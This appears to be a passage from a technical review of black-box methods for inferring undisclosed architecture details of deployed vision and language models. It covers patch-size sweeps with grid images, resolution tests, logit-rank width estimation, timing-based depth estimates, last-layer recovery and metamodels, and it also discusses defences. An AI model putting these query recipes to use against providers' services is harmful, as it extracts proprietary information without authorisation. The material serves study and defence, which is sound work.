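To find out how surprising such a value is, Hu and colleagues used a permutation test, which compares the result with the results of shuffled data. They shuffled the accuracies randomly among the cell sizes, computed the statistic again, and repeated this $B$ times. Let $t^{(b)}(T)$ be the statistic after shuffle $b$, and let the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ be 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The p-value is

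$$p(T) = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\{t^{(b)}(T) \le t(T)\}}{B + 1}$$

If the model has no period of $T$, the true arrangement should look like any other shuffle. In the example, there are 45 ways to choose two accuracies out of ten, and only one gives a statistic as low as −9.0, so the p-value would be about 1/45, or 0.02. A sweep of 40 cell sizes that includes four multiples has 91,390 possible choices, so it can produce much smaller p-values.

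The test assumes that, without a period, any of the accuracies could have occurred at any cell size. It doesn't require the accuracies to follow a bell curve. A steady rise in accuracy with cell size would violate the test's assumption, but the effect should be limited because the multiples of $T$ are spread evenly across the sweep.

Hu and colleagues chose the period with the smallest p-value. For GPT-4.1-mini, a period of 16 had $t = -4.97$ and $p = 0.0001$. The next best was 8, with $t = -1.57$ and $p = 0.01$, and every other candidate had a p-value of at least 0.24. A period of 8 also has a fairly low p-value because half of its multiples are multiples of 16. If 8 were the true period, accuracy would also drop at 40, 56 and 72 pixels, but the reported dips don't include those sizes.

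### Padding the image

If the first sweep shows no period, the investigator can put the grid in the top-left corner of a larger square canvas, $L$ pixels wide, and fill the rest with black. The canvas stays the same size throughout the sweep. A model with fixed resizing then scales the whole canvas by $S/L$, and a cell of $D$ pixels becomes $DS/L$ pixels wide. It lines up with the patches when

$$\frac{DS}{L} = kP, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad D = k\,\frac{PL}{S}$$

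The dips therefore repeat with period $T = PL/S$. The investigator knows $L$ and measures $T$, which gives the ratio $S/P = L/T$.

The position of the grid matters as much as the cell size. The grid starts in the top-left corner, at the edge of a patch. If it started five pixels further in, a cell size of 32 would put every cell edge inside a 16-pixel patch, and the dip would disappear.

On a 448-pixel canvas, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped at cell sizes of 28, 42, 56 and 70 pixels. The period is 14, so $S/P = 448/14 = 32$, which means that the model divides each side of the image into 32 patches. This ratio predicts the period for any other canvas, and Hu and colleagues tested three more:

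| Canvas $L$ (pixels) | Predicted period $L/32$ | $t$ at that period | p-value | Next-best period and its p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 14 (used to find the ratio) | −2.53 | 0.0001 | 21 (0.0001) |
| 480 | 15 | −1.66 | 0.0001 | 10 (0.07) |
| 512 | 16 | −2.37 | 0.0001 | 8 (0.01) |
| 544 | 17 | −1.57 | 0.01 | 19 (0.30) |

The first row is ambiguous because a period of 21 has the same p-value as 14 and an even more negative statistic, −4.82. The p-values may be tied only because 9,999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.0001. The other canvases rule out 21. If it were the true period at 448 pixels, the period at 512 pixels would be 24, but 24 has a p-value of 0.29 there.

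The last row would also be weak evidence by itself, because someone who tests 20 candidate periods has roughly an 18% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower by luck, if the tests are independent. But 17 was already the period expected from the smaller canvases, so the investigator is testing only that one. The strongest evidence for fixed resizing is that the period grows in proportion to the canvas.

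### Choosing the internal resolution

A ratio of 32 fits an internal resolution of 448 with 14-pixel patches, 480 with 15, 512 with 16 and 544 with 17. Padding cannot distinguish these combinations, because the period depends only on the ratio.

The third stage uses the fact that resizing an image changes its pixels slightly. If the investigator resizes an image to the model's internal resolution before sending it, the model does not resize it again. The model then processes almost the same pixels as when it resizes the original itself, so it should usually give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the investigator resizes the image to any other size, the model resizes it a second time, and the extra distortion changes the answer more often.

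To compare two candidate resolutions $a$ and $b$, the investigator sends each test image three times: in its original size, resized to $a$, and resized to $b$. Candidate $a$ wins if its version matches the original answer and the version for $b$ does not. If both match or neither does, the image counts as a tie and the investigator ignores it. With $Y_a$ and $Y_b$ as the numbers of wins,

$$z = \frac{Y_a - Y_b}{\sqrt{Y_a + Y_b}}$$

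If the two candidates are equally good, each win is equally likely to go to either one. The difference $Y_a - Y_b$ then has mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{Y_a + Y_b}$, so $z$ measures how many standard deviations the result is from an even split. The threshold of 0.001 that Hu and colleagues chose corresponds to a $z$ of about 3.1.

For GPT-4o, 512 beat 448 by 320 wins to 109, with 771 ties:

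$$z = \frac{320 - 109}{\sqrt{320 + 109}} = \frac{211}{20.7} \approx 10.2$$

A resolution of 512 also beat 480 by 383 to 118 ($z = 11.8$) and 544 by 413 to 125. Hu and colleagues report $z = 13.3$ for the comparison with 544, but those counts give 12.4, which does not change the conclusion. The three losing candidates were nearly tied with each other, with $z$ no higher than 1.2. The internal resolution is therefore 512, and the patch size is 512/32 = 16.

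The consistency test does not simply favour larger images, which keep more detail, since it selected 512 over 544. InternVL 3.5, an open model that resizes images to 448 pixels, provides a better check. Its second-stage results showed the same pattern as GPT-4o's, with no period in the unpadded sweep, a period of 14 on a 448-pixel canvas and a period of 16 on a 512-pixel canvas, but the consistency test correctly selected 448. This is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' report that the model turns an image into 1,024 patch tokens, or 32 by 32.

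The published comparison for GPT-4o covers only four candidates, which is the main gap in the result. An internal resolution of 256 with 8-pixel patches, or 1,024 with 32-pixel patches, would give the same ratio of resolution to patch size. The documentation makes 512 more plausible, because at the higher detail settings OpenAI bills GPT-4o images by the number of 512-pixel squares needed to cover them.

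### How far the results can be checked

Hu and colleagues applied the method to seven models:

| Model | Inferred resizing | Inferred patch size | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Dynamic | 16 | Published settings |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Dynamic | 14 | Published settings |
| InternVL 3.5 30B | Fixed, 448 | 14 | Published settings |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Dynamic | 16 | Billing rules, in part |
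| GPT-4o | Fixed, 512 | 16 | Billing rules, in part |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | Dynamic | 14 | Image documentation, in part |

The first three rows are the best evidence that the method works, because anyone can compare them with the models' configuration files. Together they cover both kinds of resizing. The Qwen3-VL result is clear, with dips at 48, 64 and 80 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL was less accurate overall and had wider dips, which were most consistent with a period near 14.

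Rounding could explain the wider dips. Hu and colleagues mention it as one of the undocumented steps that a model may apply to images. If a model rounded each side of the image to the nearest multiple of 28, 6 by 6 grids with cells of 40 to 44 pixels, which are 240 to 264 pixels wide, would all become 252 pixels wide. Their cells would be 42 pixels wide, exactly three 14-pixel patches, so accuracy would drop across the whole range.

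The developers of the other models don't publish the encoder's settings, but their documentation supports the findings about resizing. Anthropic, Claude's developer, listed 1092 by 1092 pixels as the largest square image that it would not resize for Claude 3.7. The largest cell size with a reported dip for Claude was 84 pixels, which makes a grid only 504 pixels wide. OpenAI's limits for GPT-4.1-mini are also far above the size of these grids. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the current service pads images only at the bottom and right, so the top-left corner stays in place, as the method requires.

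The documentation gives larger patches than the method does. Anthropic's *Vision* describes patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and OpenAI counts 32-pixel patches for GPT-4.1-mini, both twice the inferred width. Probably the encoder uses the smaller patches and the model later merges each two-by-two block of them into one token. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar compression step in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions smaller patches, so the merging is an inference for their models.

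### Is Claude's patch size 14, 21 or 28?

The statistical test could not have produced a period of 28 pixels for Claude 3.7, because Hu and colleagues only tried periods from 8 to 27. However, accuracy dropped at 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, and a period of 28 doesn't explain the drops at 42 and 70, which are odd multiples of 14.

This argument depends on how deep those dips are. With 28-pixel patches and 42-pixel cells, the grid's inner edges would lie at 42, 84, 126, 168 and 210 pixels. The edges at 84 and 168 would coincide with patch edges, so the grid would be somewhat harder to count than usual. A 28-pixel patch could therefore cause shallow dips at cell sizes of 42 and 70 pixels. With 14-pixel patches, all five edges would coincide with patch edges, and these dips should be about as deep as the others. Hu and colleagues describe pronounced dips at all five cell sizes, which favours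 14-pixel patches. For GPT-4.1-mini, the dips at 48 and 80 pixels distinguish 16-pixel patches from 32-pixel patches in the same way.

A period of 21 was also statistically significant for Claude 3.7. Hu and colleagues attribute this to 21 being 1.5 times 14. Two multiples of 21 (42 and 84) are also multiples of 14, and at a third, 63, two of the five inner edges coincide with the edges of 14-pixel patches. But a period of 21 would not explain the dips at 28, 56 and 70, so an investigator should look at the individual dips before accepting the period with the lowest p-value.

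### Cost

A full sweep covers about 40 cell sizes with 1,200 images each, or 48,000 queries. This takes on the order of ten million tokens if the model answers without a long chain of reasoning. Hu and colleagues could already see the dips with about 200 images per cell size, or 8,000 queries, which costs roughly $10 to $50.

A model with fixed resizing requires more queries, because the investigator needs a separate sweep for each canvas. The consistency test adds relatively few. With 1,200 images and four candidate resolutions, it takes 6,000 queries if the investigator reuses the answers across comparisons. Even with these additions, finding the patch size takes far fewer queries than the 28 million that Kim and Kim's method would need for 12 attention heads, and it works with ordinary images.

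### Later models

The newest model in these experiments is Claude 4.5, and no one seems to have published the same sweep for its successors or for OpenAI's newer models. Claude 4.5 reasons better than Claude 3.7 but had dips at the same five cell sizes, so its better reasoning did not remove them.

The documentation suggests that the first stage is still the right place to start. Anthropic uses the same 28-pixel blocks for all current Claude models, with higher size limits for Claude 4.7 and later. Customers can ask the service to reject oversized images instead of resizing them, so an investigator can rule out resizing during a sweep. OpenAI counts 32-pixel patches for models up to GPT-6 Astra and does not enlarge small images. At the "low" setting, GPT-6 Astra shrinks images to fit within 512 pixels, so a sweep of 6 by 6 grids would have to stop at 85-pixel cells.

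If these encoders still use patches half as wide as the documented ones, we predict that accuracy will drop at multiples of 14 pixels for Claude and 16 for GPT-6 Astra. Other encoders still use these patch sizes. For example, the encoder in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), modelled on that of the recent Chinese model Kimi K3, has 14-pixel patches.

A stronger model may count a 6 by 6 grid correctly even when its edges line up with the patches, which would leave no dips to find. Zhang and colleagues asked two later models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, to write out three-colour grids cell by cell. GPT-5-mini got 97.3% of the 6 by 6 grids entirely right, and Gemini got 99.0%. On 9 by 9 grids, GPT-5-mini got none right, while Gemini got 97.3%. Gemini failed on every 20 by 20 grid.

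These scores suggest that an investigator would have to choose $N$ separately for each model, so that the model is usually but not always right. They don't show the patch size, because every image was 512 pixels wide and the cells shrank as their number grew.

### When the method fails

The procedure assumes that the model does not crop the image and treats the height and width of a square image alike. An investigator can check for cropping by putting short text within a few pixels of each border and asking the model to read it.

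Some cropping causes no problem for square images. The training pipeline in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* resizes the shorter side of an image to 224 pixels and then keeps the central 224 by 224 square. The crop removes nothing from a square image, so a similar pipeline in a deployed model would behave like ordinary fixed resizing.

Cropping that depends on the content is much harder to handle. *Input-Adaptive Visual Preprocessing for Efficient Fast Vision-Language Model Inference* (2025) describes a system that chooses the crop and resolution for each image. It might crop out the black padding, and the scale would then depend on the grid instead of the canvas. Random resizing causes a similar problem, as does processing different images at different scales, because there is no single $S$ to find. Hu and colleagues recommend reporting the resolution as non-identifiable in such cases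 instead of forcing an estimate. They mean only that this procedure cannot determine the resolution, and other queries might still do so.

Even a clear period shows only that the model cuts images into patches, not that a ViT processes them. The same dips could appear in a model with no separate image encoder, which turns patches into vectors and passes them straight to the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* also tests models of this kind.

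### Defences

Hu and colleagues suggest several ways for a developer to hide these parameters. The service could vary its preprocessing at random or send images through different pipelines. It could also look for and limit the long series of similar images that a sweep requires. Finally, the developer could change how the model cuts up the image, for example with convolutional layers. If neighbouring patches overlap, an edge between two of them can still appear inside a token.

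A small random shift might be a sufficient defence. Suppose the service moved each image by 0 to 15 pixels in each direction before cutting it into 16-pixel patches. A grid that would otherwise line up perfectly with the patches would then do so in both directions for only one query in 256. The dips would almost vanish, and recovering them by averaging would take an impractical number of queries. This estimate comes from the geometry, and Hu and colleagues did not test any of the defences.

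Some changes proposed for other reasons might have a similar effect. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan runs a ViT with the patch grid in several positions and averages the outputs, because the grid's position affects what the tokens contain near boundaries. With four positions and no extra training, this improved results on tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation. An edge that falls between patches in one position would fall inside them in another, so the averaging could also weaken the dips.

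*Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang et al., 2025) reports 84.6% accuracy on ImageNet with one-pixel patches, which turn a 224 by 224 image into 50,176 tokens. A sweep of cell sizes would show no period for such a model, because every cell size is a multiple of the patch size. But the model has to process 256 times as many tokens as with 16-pixel patches.

Random preprocessing also causes problems for ordinary customers. Claude can return the pixel coordinates of an object or a button, but these refer to the resized image. Anthropic publishes its exact resizing rule, with code, so that customers can convert the coordinates back. If the service resized images at random, it would have to report the new size of each image or convert the coordinates itself.

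## Finding the width of the model from the rank of its outputs

Plain text answers are enough to find the patch size, but finding the width requires scores, the second level of access. A transformer's last step multiplies a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width, by a matrix to get one logit per class. If there are more classes than $d$, the logits can vary in only $d$ directions, so counting those directions gives the width. Two research groups used this in 2024 to measure the width of OpenAI's language models. No one seems to have published the same experiment on an image classifier, but the algebra applies to a ViT with small changes.

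### Why the width limits the outputs

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the final vector for one input, with $d$ numbers, and let $W$ be the matrix of the output layer, with one row per class. The logits are $\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h}$. Suppose $d = 2$ and there are four classes:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three images with final vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1) have the logits (2, 1, 3, 1), (1, 3, 4, −2) and (3, −1, 2, 4). The third list of logits is twice the first minus the second, because the final vectors are related in the same way. The first two final vectors span the plane, so the final vector of any further image is a linear combination of them, and its logits are the same combination of the first two lists.

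The table of these logits has rank 2, since only two of its columns are linearly independent. In general, a table of logits has rank at most $d$, however many inputs the investigator sends. The rank is exactly $d$ if the final vectors and the rows of $W$ each span all $d$ dimensions.

Rounding errors make almost any real table technically full rank, so investigators look at its singular values. These measure how much the table varies along perpendicular directions, in decreasing order. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In the example they are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. If the service returned 3.1 instead of 3 for the third image's first logit, the last singular value would rise from 0 to about 0.03. The second would still be more than 100 times larger, so investigators could infer the width from the drop after it.

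### Measuring production language models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on six open language models. They sent random prompts, put the logits in a matrix and looked for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values. For five of the models, whose true widths ranged from 1,600 to 8,192, the estimates were off by at most one.

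The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, like ViT-B, but for which the method gave 757. When Carlini and colleagues looked at the model's final vectors directly, they found only 757 directions at its normal precision. At higher precision they found all 768, but the last dozen or so were much weaker than the rest. The method therefore counts the directions that a model detectably uses, which can be slightly fewer than its width.

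OpenAI's interface did not return all the logits. It returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Adding a large bias $B$ to token $i$ brings it into the top five. If $y_i$ is its log-probability and $y_R$ is that of a reference token without a bias, the difference between their logits follows:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

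Each query gives four logits this way, and the investigator needs only slightly more than $d$ logits per prompt, not those for the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 for a model called ada and 2,048 for babbage, for one or two dollars each. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were right and asked them not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models.

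In the same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the width was 4,096, because the widths of language models are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the rank. That guess is plausible, but it requires about 500 of the outputs to have been corrupted, and the drop only shows that the width is at most about 4,650.

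OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the method. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. The method still worked but needed more queries. An investigator can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias required shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The best version of this approach took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query before.

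### NightVision

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now offer no logit bias and reveal only the log-probability of the token that the model produces. Its method, NightVision, estimates the width from that log-probability alone.

Each row of the table is a prompt and each column is a token. The table is hard to fill in because each query fills only one cell, in a random column. Ellis and colleagues therefore repeat every prompt many times and keep the tokens that have appeared at least once for every prompt, which they call the common set. If three prompts have produced {cat, dog, sun}, {cat, sun, tree} and {box, cat, sun}, the common set is {cat, sun}.

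The common set must contain more than $d$ tokens, so the prompts have to make the next token very hard to predict. NightVision uses 20,000 strings of five random characters, drawn from many scripts, emoji and mathematical symbols. It also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to 2. It samples each prompt up to a million times, then discards the prompts and tokens with the most missing entries until the table is complete.

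The singular values of this table decline smoothly, without a sharp drop. Ellis and colleagues square them, apply an arctangent to compress the large ones, and look for the sharpest bend in part of the resulting curve. They then round the position of the bend up to a multiple of 128, because most models have widths that are multiples of 128.

On 32 open language models, NightVision's estimates of the width had an average error of 23%. They were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. Always guessing 2,048 would have given an average error of 41%, but the exact width for 11 models. NightVision is therefore useful for telling a narrow model from a wide one, but not for finding the exact width.

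Its largest errors, between 49% and 64%, may come from too few samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, the method searched the curve only up to 3,077, even with the largest number of samples.

NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, 12 to 190 times as many as the method of Carlini and colleagues. At one dollar per million tokens, that would cost more than $200,000. NightVision also needs log-probabilities, which not every model returns.

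### Response time as evidence of depth

The rank of the outputs contains no information about depth, but the time a model takes to answer does. Even a layer with all its weights set to zero, which no output can reveal, takes time to run. NightVision uses the formula

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where $T$ is the response time, $L$ the number of layers and $\ell$ the number of tokens in the prompt. The $\ell^2$ comes from attention, which compares every token with every other and takes up most of the time when the prompt is very long. Ellis and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from models of known depth. They then time the unknown model on long prompts that ask for a single token in reply, and solve for $L$. This step takes only about 10 million tokens, but it inherits any error in the width: if the estimate of $d$ is 20% too low, the estimate of $L$ is 25% too high.

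Even when Ellis and colleagues used the true width, their estimates of depth and total number of parameters were each off by about 53% on average for models with at least three billion parameters. For many smaller models, the error was over 100%. With estimated widths, they report average errors of 25% for depth and 65% for parameters in models from 4 to 30 billion parameters. Always guessing 32 layers would be more accurate than either set of depth estimates, with an average error of about 17% on the test models above three billion parameters. The method did better on some models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, where the depth was off by 16%.

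Timing would probably work less well on a ViT, though no one seems to have tested this. A ViT-B/16 always processes 197 tokens, so the investigator cannot vary $\ell$. Attention also accounts for little of the running time at that length. Ellis and colleagues give a formula for the length at which attention starts to dominate. Adapted to the feed-forward unit of a ViT-B, it gives about 2,800 tokens, or an image roughly 850 pixels wide with 16-pixel patches.

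### What an image classifier would reveal

The rest of the argument for ViTs is a derivation, not an experimental result. The final layer normalisation first centres and scales the class token, giving a vector $\mathbf{n}$ whose entries sum to zero. It then multiplies $\mathbf{n}$ entry by entry by a learned vector $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and adds another, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. With an output layer that has weights $W$ and constants $\mathbf{b}$, the log-probabilities are

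$$\log \mathbf{p} = W(\boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \mathbf{n} + \boldsymbol{\beta}) + \mathbf{b} - s\mathbf{1}$$

where $s$ is the normalising constant of the softmax for that image, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.

The investigator centres the table twice. Subtracting each image's mean over the classes removes $s$, which is the same for every class. Subtracting each class's mean over the images then removes $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, which are the same for every image. This leaves

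$$P\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(\boldsymbol{\gamma})\,(\mathbf{n} - \bar{\mathbf{n}})$$

where $P$ stands for subtracting the mean over classes and $\bar{\mathbf{n}}$ is the average of $\mathbf{n}$ over the images. The entries of $\mathbf{n} - \bar{\mathbf{n}}$ sum to zero, so only $d - 1$ of them can vary independently. After the first centring, the $C$ values for each image also sum to zero, which leaves $C - 1$. The rank is therefore at most the smaller of $d - 1$ and $C - 1$. Without any centring it could be as high as $d + 1$, because $s$ and the constants each add a direction.

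The three standard sizes would give these ranks:

| Model | Width | 100 classes | 1,000 classes | 21,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 768 | 99 | 767 | 767 |
| ViT-L | 1,024 | 99 | 999 | 1,023 |
| ViT-H | 1,280 | 99 | 999 | 1,279 |

With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the singular values of a ViT-B's outputs drop after the 767th, so the investigator can infer its width. A ViT-L or ViT-H fills all 999 available dimensions, so the investigator learns only that the width is at least 1,000, which still rules out ViT-B. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) gives an example of the same limit in a Swin transformer, a ViT variant, whose output layer reduces 1,536 final features to 1,000 dimensions. With about 21,000 classes, as in ImageNet-21k, the investigator could distinguish all three ViT sizes if the output layer is linear.

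Carlini and colleagues used the missing dimension to tell layer normalisation from RMSNorm, a simpler version that does not subtract the mean. With RMSNorm, a model of width 768 would show a drop after 768 instead of 767.

The number of images must exceed the width by enough to make the drop in singular values visible. Finlayson and colleagues used about 1,000 extra outputs, and the same margin would require fewer than 1,800 images for a ViT-B. If the service returns every score, this takes fewer queries than a small patch-size sweep, which needs 8,000.

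The argument also assumes that the final vectors of a ViT vary in every direction they can. *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2025) provides some support. It measures how many of a model's dimensions are needed to keep 99% of the energy (the sum of squares) of its last-layer features, for nearly all of 1,000 ImageNet images. ViT-Large needed 933 out of 1,024. A ViT-Base trained to fill in missing patches needed only 585 out of 768, so some of its directions must be weak. However, these numbers are for patch tokens, and a classifier may use the class token's dimensions differently.

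### Rounded scores

Finding the width requires precise outputs because the logits vary very little in some directions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, trained small ViT variants without separate feed-forward units to sort images into 100 classes. Between 25 and 32 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, although up to 99 were available after centring. Counting only the large singular values would therefore give a number far below the width. The drop that marks the width comes among the small singular values, where rounding errors can hide it.

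In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added random errors to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64 and logits of about 1 in size. With errors of about 0.1, the 64th singular value was still 25 times the 65th. With errors of about 1, the ratio fell to 2.6, but the method still gave the right width. A trained ViT would probably tolerate less error, because its weakest directions are weaker relative to its average direction than the toy model's are.

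Rounded probabilities are worse than rounded logits. If a service rounds to four decimal places, each probability can be off by up to 0.00005. That error can change the log-probability by about 0.005 for a class with a probability of 0.01, and by about 0.05 for a class at 0.001. A class below 0.00005 appears as zero, which has no logarithm. If the classifier is confident, most of the 1,000 classes will round to zero.

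Ambiguous images would help by spreading the probability over more classes, much as NightVision's random strings do. Sending more images would also help, because their rounding errors would partly average out.

Some services, perhaps including Google Cloud's, score each label separately with a sigmoid instead of using one softmax for all labels. The investigator can then compute each logit directly as $\ln(p/(1-p))$ and skip the first centring.

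### Short lists of scores

Many services return only the top label, as *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) points out, and the rank method cannot be used without scores. A list of the five highest scores is hardly better, because a model with a width of five could reproduce any five scores for every image. To find a width of 768, the investigator needs scores for at least 768 classes for each image.

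The methods for language models do not solve this problem. NightVision relies on the model choosing tokens at random, so that repeating a prompt reveals new columns of the table, but a classifier usually returns the same list for the same image. The older method relies on the customer being able to add a bias to each logit, and ordinary image classification has no equivalent.

Vision-language models sometimes return log-probabilities, but the rank of those outputs gives the width of the language model, which produces the final vector. The rank method therefore gives no information about the ViT that encodes the image, which is the component that the patch-size sweep probes.

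### Heads with an extra layer

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer when pretraining ViT on large datasets, and a linear head when fine-tuning it. The hidden layer matters most for models with 21,000 classes, which are more likely to keep their pretraining head.

If the head has a hidden layer of $m$ units, the logits are a linear function of those units instead of the class token, so the rank after centring is at most the smaller of $m$ and $C - 1$. The investigator then measures the width of the hidden layer, which is the right answer only if it happens to equal the model's width. In that case, the drop comes at 768 instead of 767.

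This error does not show up in the singular values. Khilar built a toy model that passed an eight-dimensional input through a nonlinear unit, and the rank method gave a clear answer of 40. Khilar exposed the error by examining small neighbourhoods of the recovered final vectors, which varied in only seven or eight directions. The vectors lay on a curved surface, which needs more dimensions to contain it than it has itself, just as a one-dimensional circle needs a two-dimensional plane.

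A developer could also exploit this kind of error to disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding random numbers to its final vector and extra weights to its output layer. The extra weights were too small to noticeably affect the model's predictions. A clear drop is therefore good evidence of the width only if the developer has not tried to disguise it.

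### Recovering the last layer

The investigator can also recover most of the output layer from the same table. Singular value decomposition, the calculation that produces the singular values, also returns a matrix equal to $WG$, where $G$ is some invertible $d \times d$ matrix. As with a head's query and key matrices, $G$ cancels out, because output weights $WG$ and final vectors $G^{-1}\mathbf{h}$ give the same logits as $W$ and $\mathbf{h}$. Carlini and colleagues recovered the full output layer of ada, up to $G$, for $4 and that of babbage for $12. For a ViT, the centring also removes some information, so the investigator gets only the differences between the classes' weights, without the direction that layer normalisation discards.

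Normalisation gives every $\mathbf{n}$ nearly the same length, so these vectors lie on a sphere and the logits lie on an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid determines $G$ up to a rotation. Khilar did this to machine precision on the toy model, but an ellipsoid in 767 dimensions has about 295,000 unknown coefficients, so the fit for a ViT-B would need at least that many images.

A public encoder removes the ambiguity. If a company adds its own linear output layer to an open ViT and leaves the rest unchanged, the investigator can run the open model to get $\mathbf{h}$ for each image. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) proves that the scores for $d$ suitable images determine the output weights up to a shift shared by all classes. Errors in the scores cause errors in the weights, which are larger when the images' final vectors are nearly linearly dependent.

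An auditor can use the recovered directions to identify a model even without knowing $G$. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of the language model Pythia-70M lay in the space spanned by that checkpoint's directions, but not in the spaces for the checkpoints before and after it. The same test should work on a ViT-B with 1,000 classes, whose centred outputs occupy 767 of 999 dimensions. It would fail on a ViT-L with 1,000 classes, whose centred outputs fill all 999 dimensions, because any other model's outputs would also lie in that space.

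These results do not extend to the earlier layers. Khilar assumed that the last layer was already known and studied what one can learn from the outputs about the feed-forward unit before it. In the toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in the unit's first matrix had no effect on any output, because the inputs never varied in the matching directions. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other also left every output unchanged, so even the number of neurons was not identifiable. The rank method cannot determine the number of attention heads either, because a ViT of width 768 gives a rank of at most 767 whether it has 6 heads per layer or 12.

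## Guessing depth and number of heads from reference models

Instead of timing responses, as Ellis and colleagues did to estimate depth, an investigator can compare the unknown network with networks whose designs are known. The comparison can also give an estimate of the number of heads. It takes four steps:

1. Train many reference networks with different designs.
2. Send the same set of images to each one and record the answers.
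3. Train a second model, called a metamodel, to predict the design from the answers.
4. Send the images to the unknown network and give its answers to the metamodel.

Suppose shallow reference networks tend to assign "dog" a probability of about 0.6 for an ambiguous photograph, and deep ones about 0.8. If the unknown network assigns 0.79, it is probably deep. One image would be unreliable evidence, so the metamodel combines the outputs for 100 or more images.

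This method relies on statistical tendencies. A ViT with 6 heads per layer and one with 12, trained on the same images, may give such similar answers that no metamodel can distinguish them.

### The first experiments, on convolutional networks

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) introduced the procedure three years before the first ViT. Its results are dated because they cover only convolutional networks, but later work still follows its design.

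"Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks" trained 10,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, choosing each network's settings at random. Dropping the inaccurate ones and adding ensembles of networks with identical settings brought the total to 11,282. The metamodel learned from 5,000 of these and then predicted 12 attributes of 1,000 others. Eight attributes described the architecture, such as the number of convolutional layers. The other four were the optimisation algorithm, the batch size (how many images the network processes per training step), which part of the data the network was trained on, and how large that part was.

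In the simplest version, Oh and colleagues chose 100 query images at random and kept them fixed. Each digit classifier returned ten probabilities per image, so the metamodel received 1,000 numbers. Training minimises

$$\sum_{f}\sum_{a=1}^{12} \mathcal{L}\big(m^a_\theta(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_{100})),\; y^a_f\big)$$

where $f$ runs over the reference networks, $m^a_\theta$ is the metamodel's prediction of attribute $a$, $y^a_f$ is the true value, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction.

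A stronger version also adjusts the pixels of the images $x_1, \dots, x_{100}$ to reduce the same sum. This requires gradients from the reference networks but only ordinary queries to the unknown one. Oh and colleagues also made single images for which a digit classifier's output indicates a feature of its design. Networks with max-pooling (a step that shrinks the image between layers) tend to classify one such image as "1", while networks without it tend to classify it as "0". The output correctly indicated whether max-pooling was present for 94.8% of networks.

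| Queries and outputs | Average accuracy, 12 attributes | Accuracy, number of convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 34.9% | 33.3% |
| 100 fixed images, all probabilities | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| 100 fixed images, ranking of all labels | 69.7% | 63.0% |
| 100 fixed images, least likely label | 54.4% | 48.9% |
| 100 fixed images, most likely label | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| One optimised image per attribute, most likely label | 52.7% | 54.5% |
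| 100 optimised images, all probabilities | 80.1% | 80.3% |

Oh and colleagues conclude that 100 single-label outputs reveal a great deal about a network, but this is true of the least likely label, which services don't normally return. With the most likely label, fixed images gave an accuracy less than five percentage points above chance, because good digit classifiers nearly always give the same top label.

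They also tried the method on 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five families of convolutional networks. With 100 images, the metamodel predicted the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

### Unknown training data

The digit experiments assumed that the investigator could train the reference networks on the same data as the target. *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this matters by training a metamodel of the older kind on convolutional networks that had learned from cartoons. The metamodel correctly predicted about 80% of the attributes of other cartoon-trained networks, but only about 40%, roughly chance, for networks trained on photographs or sketches.

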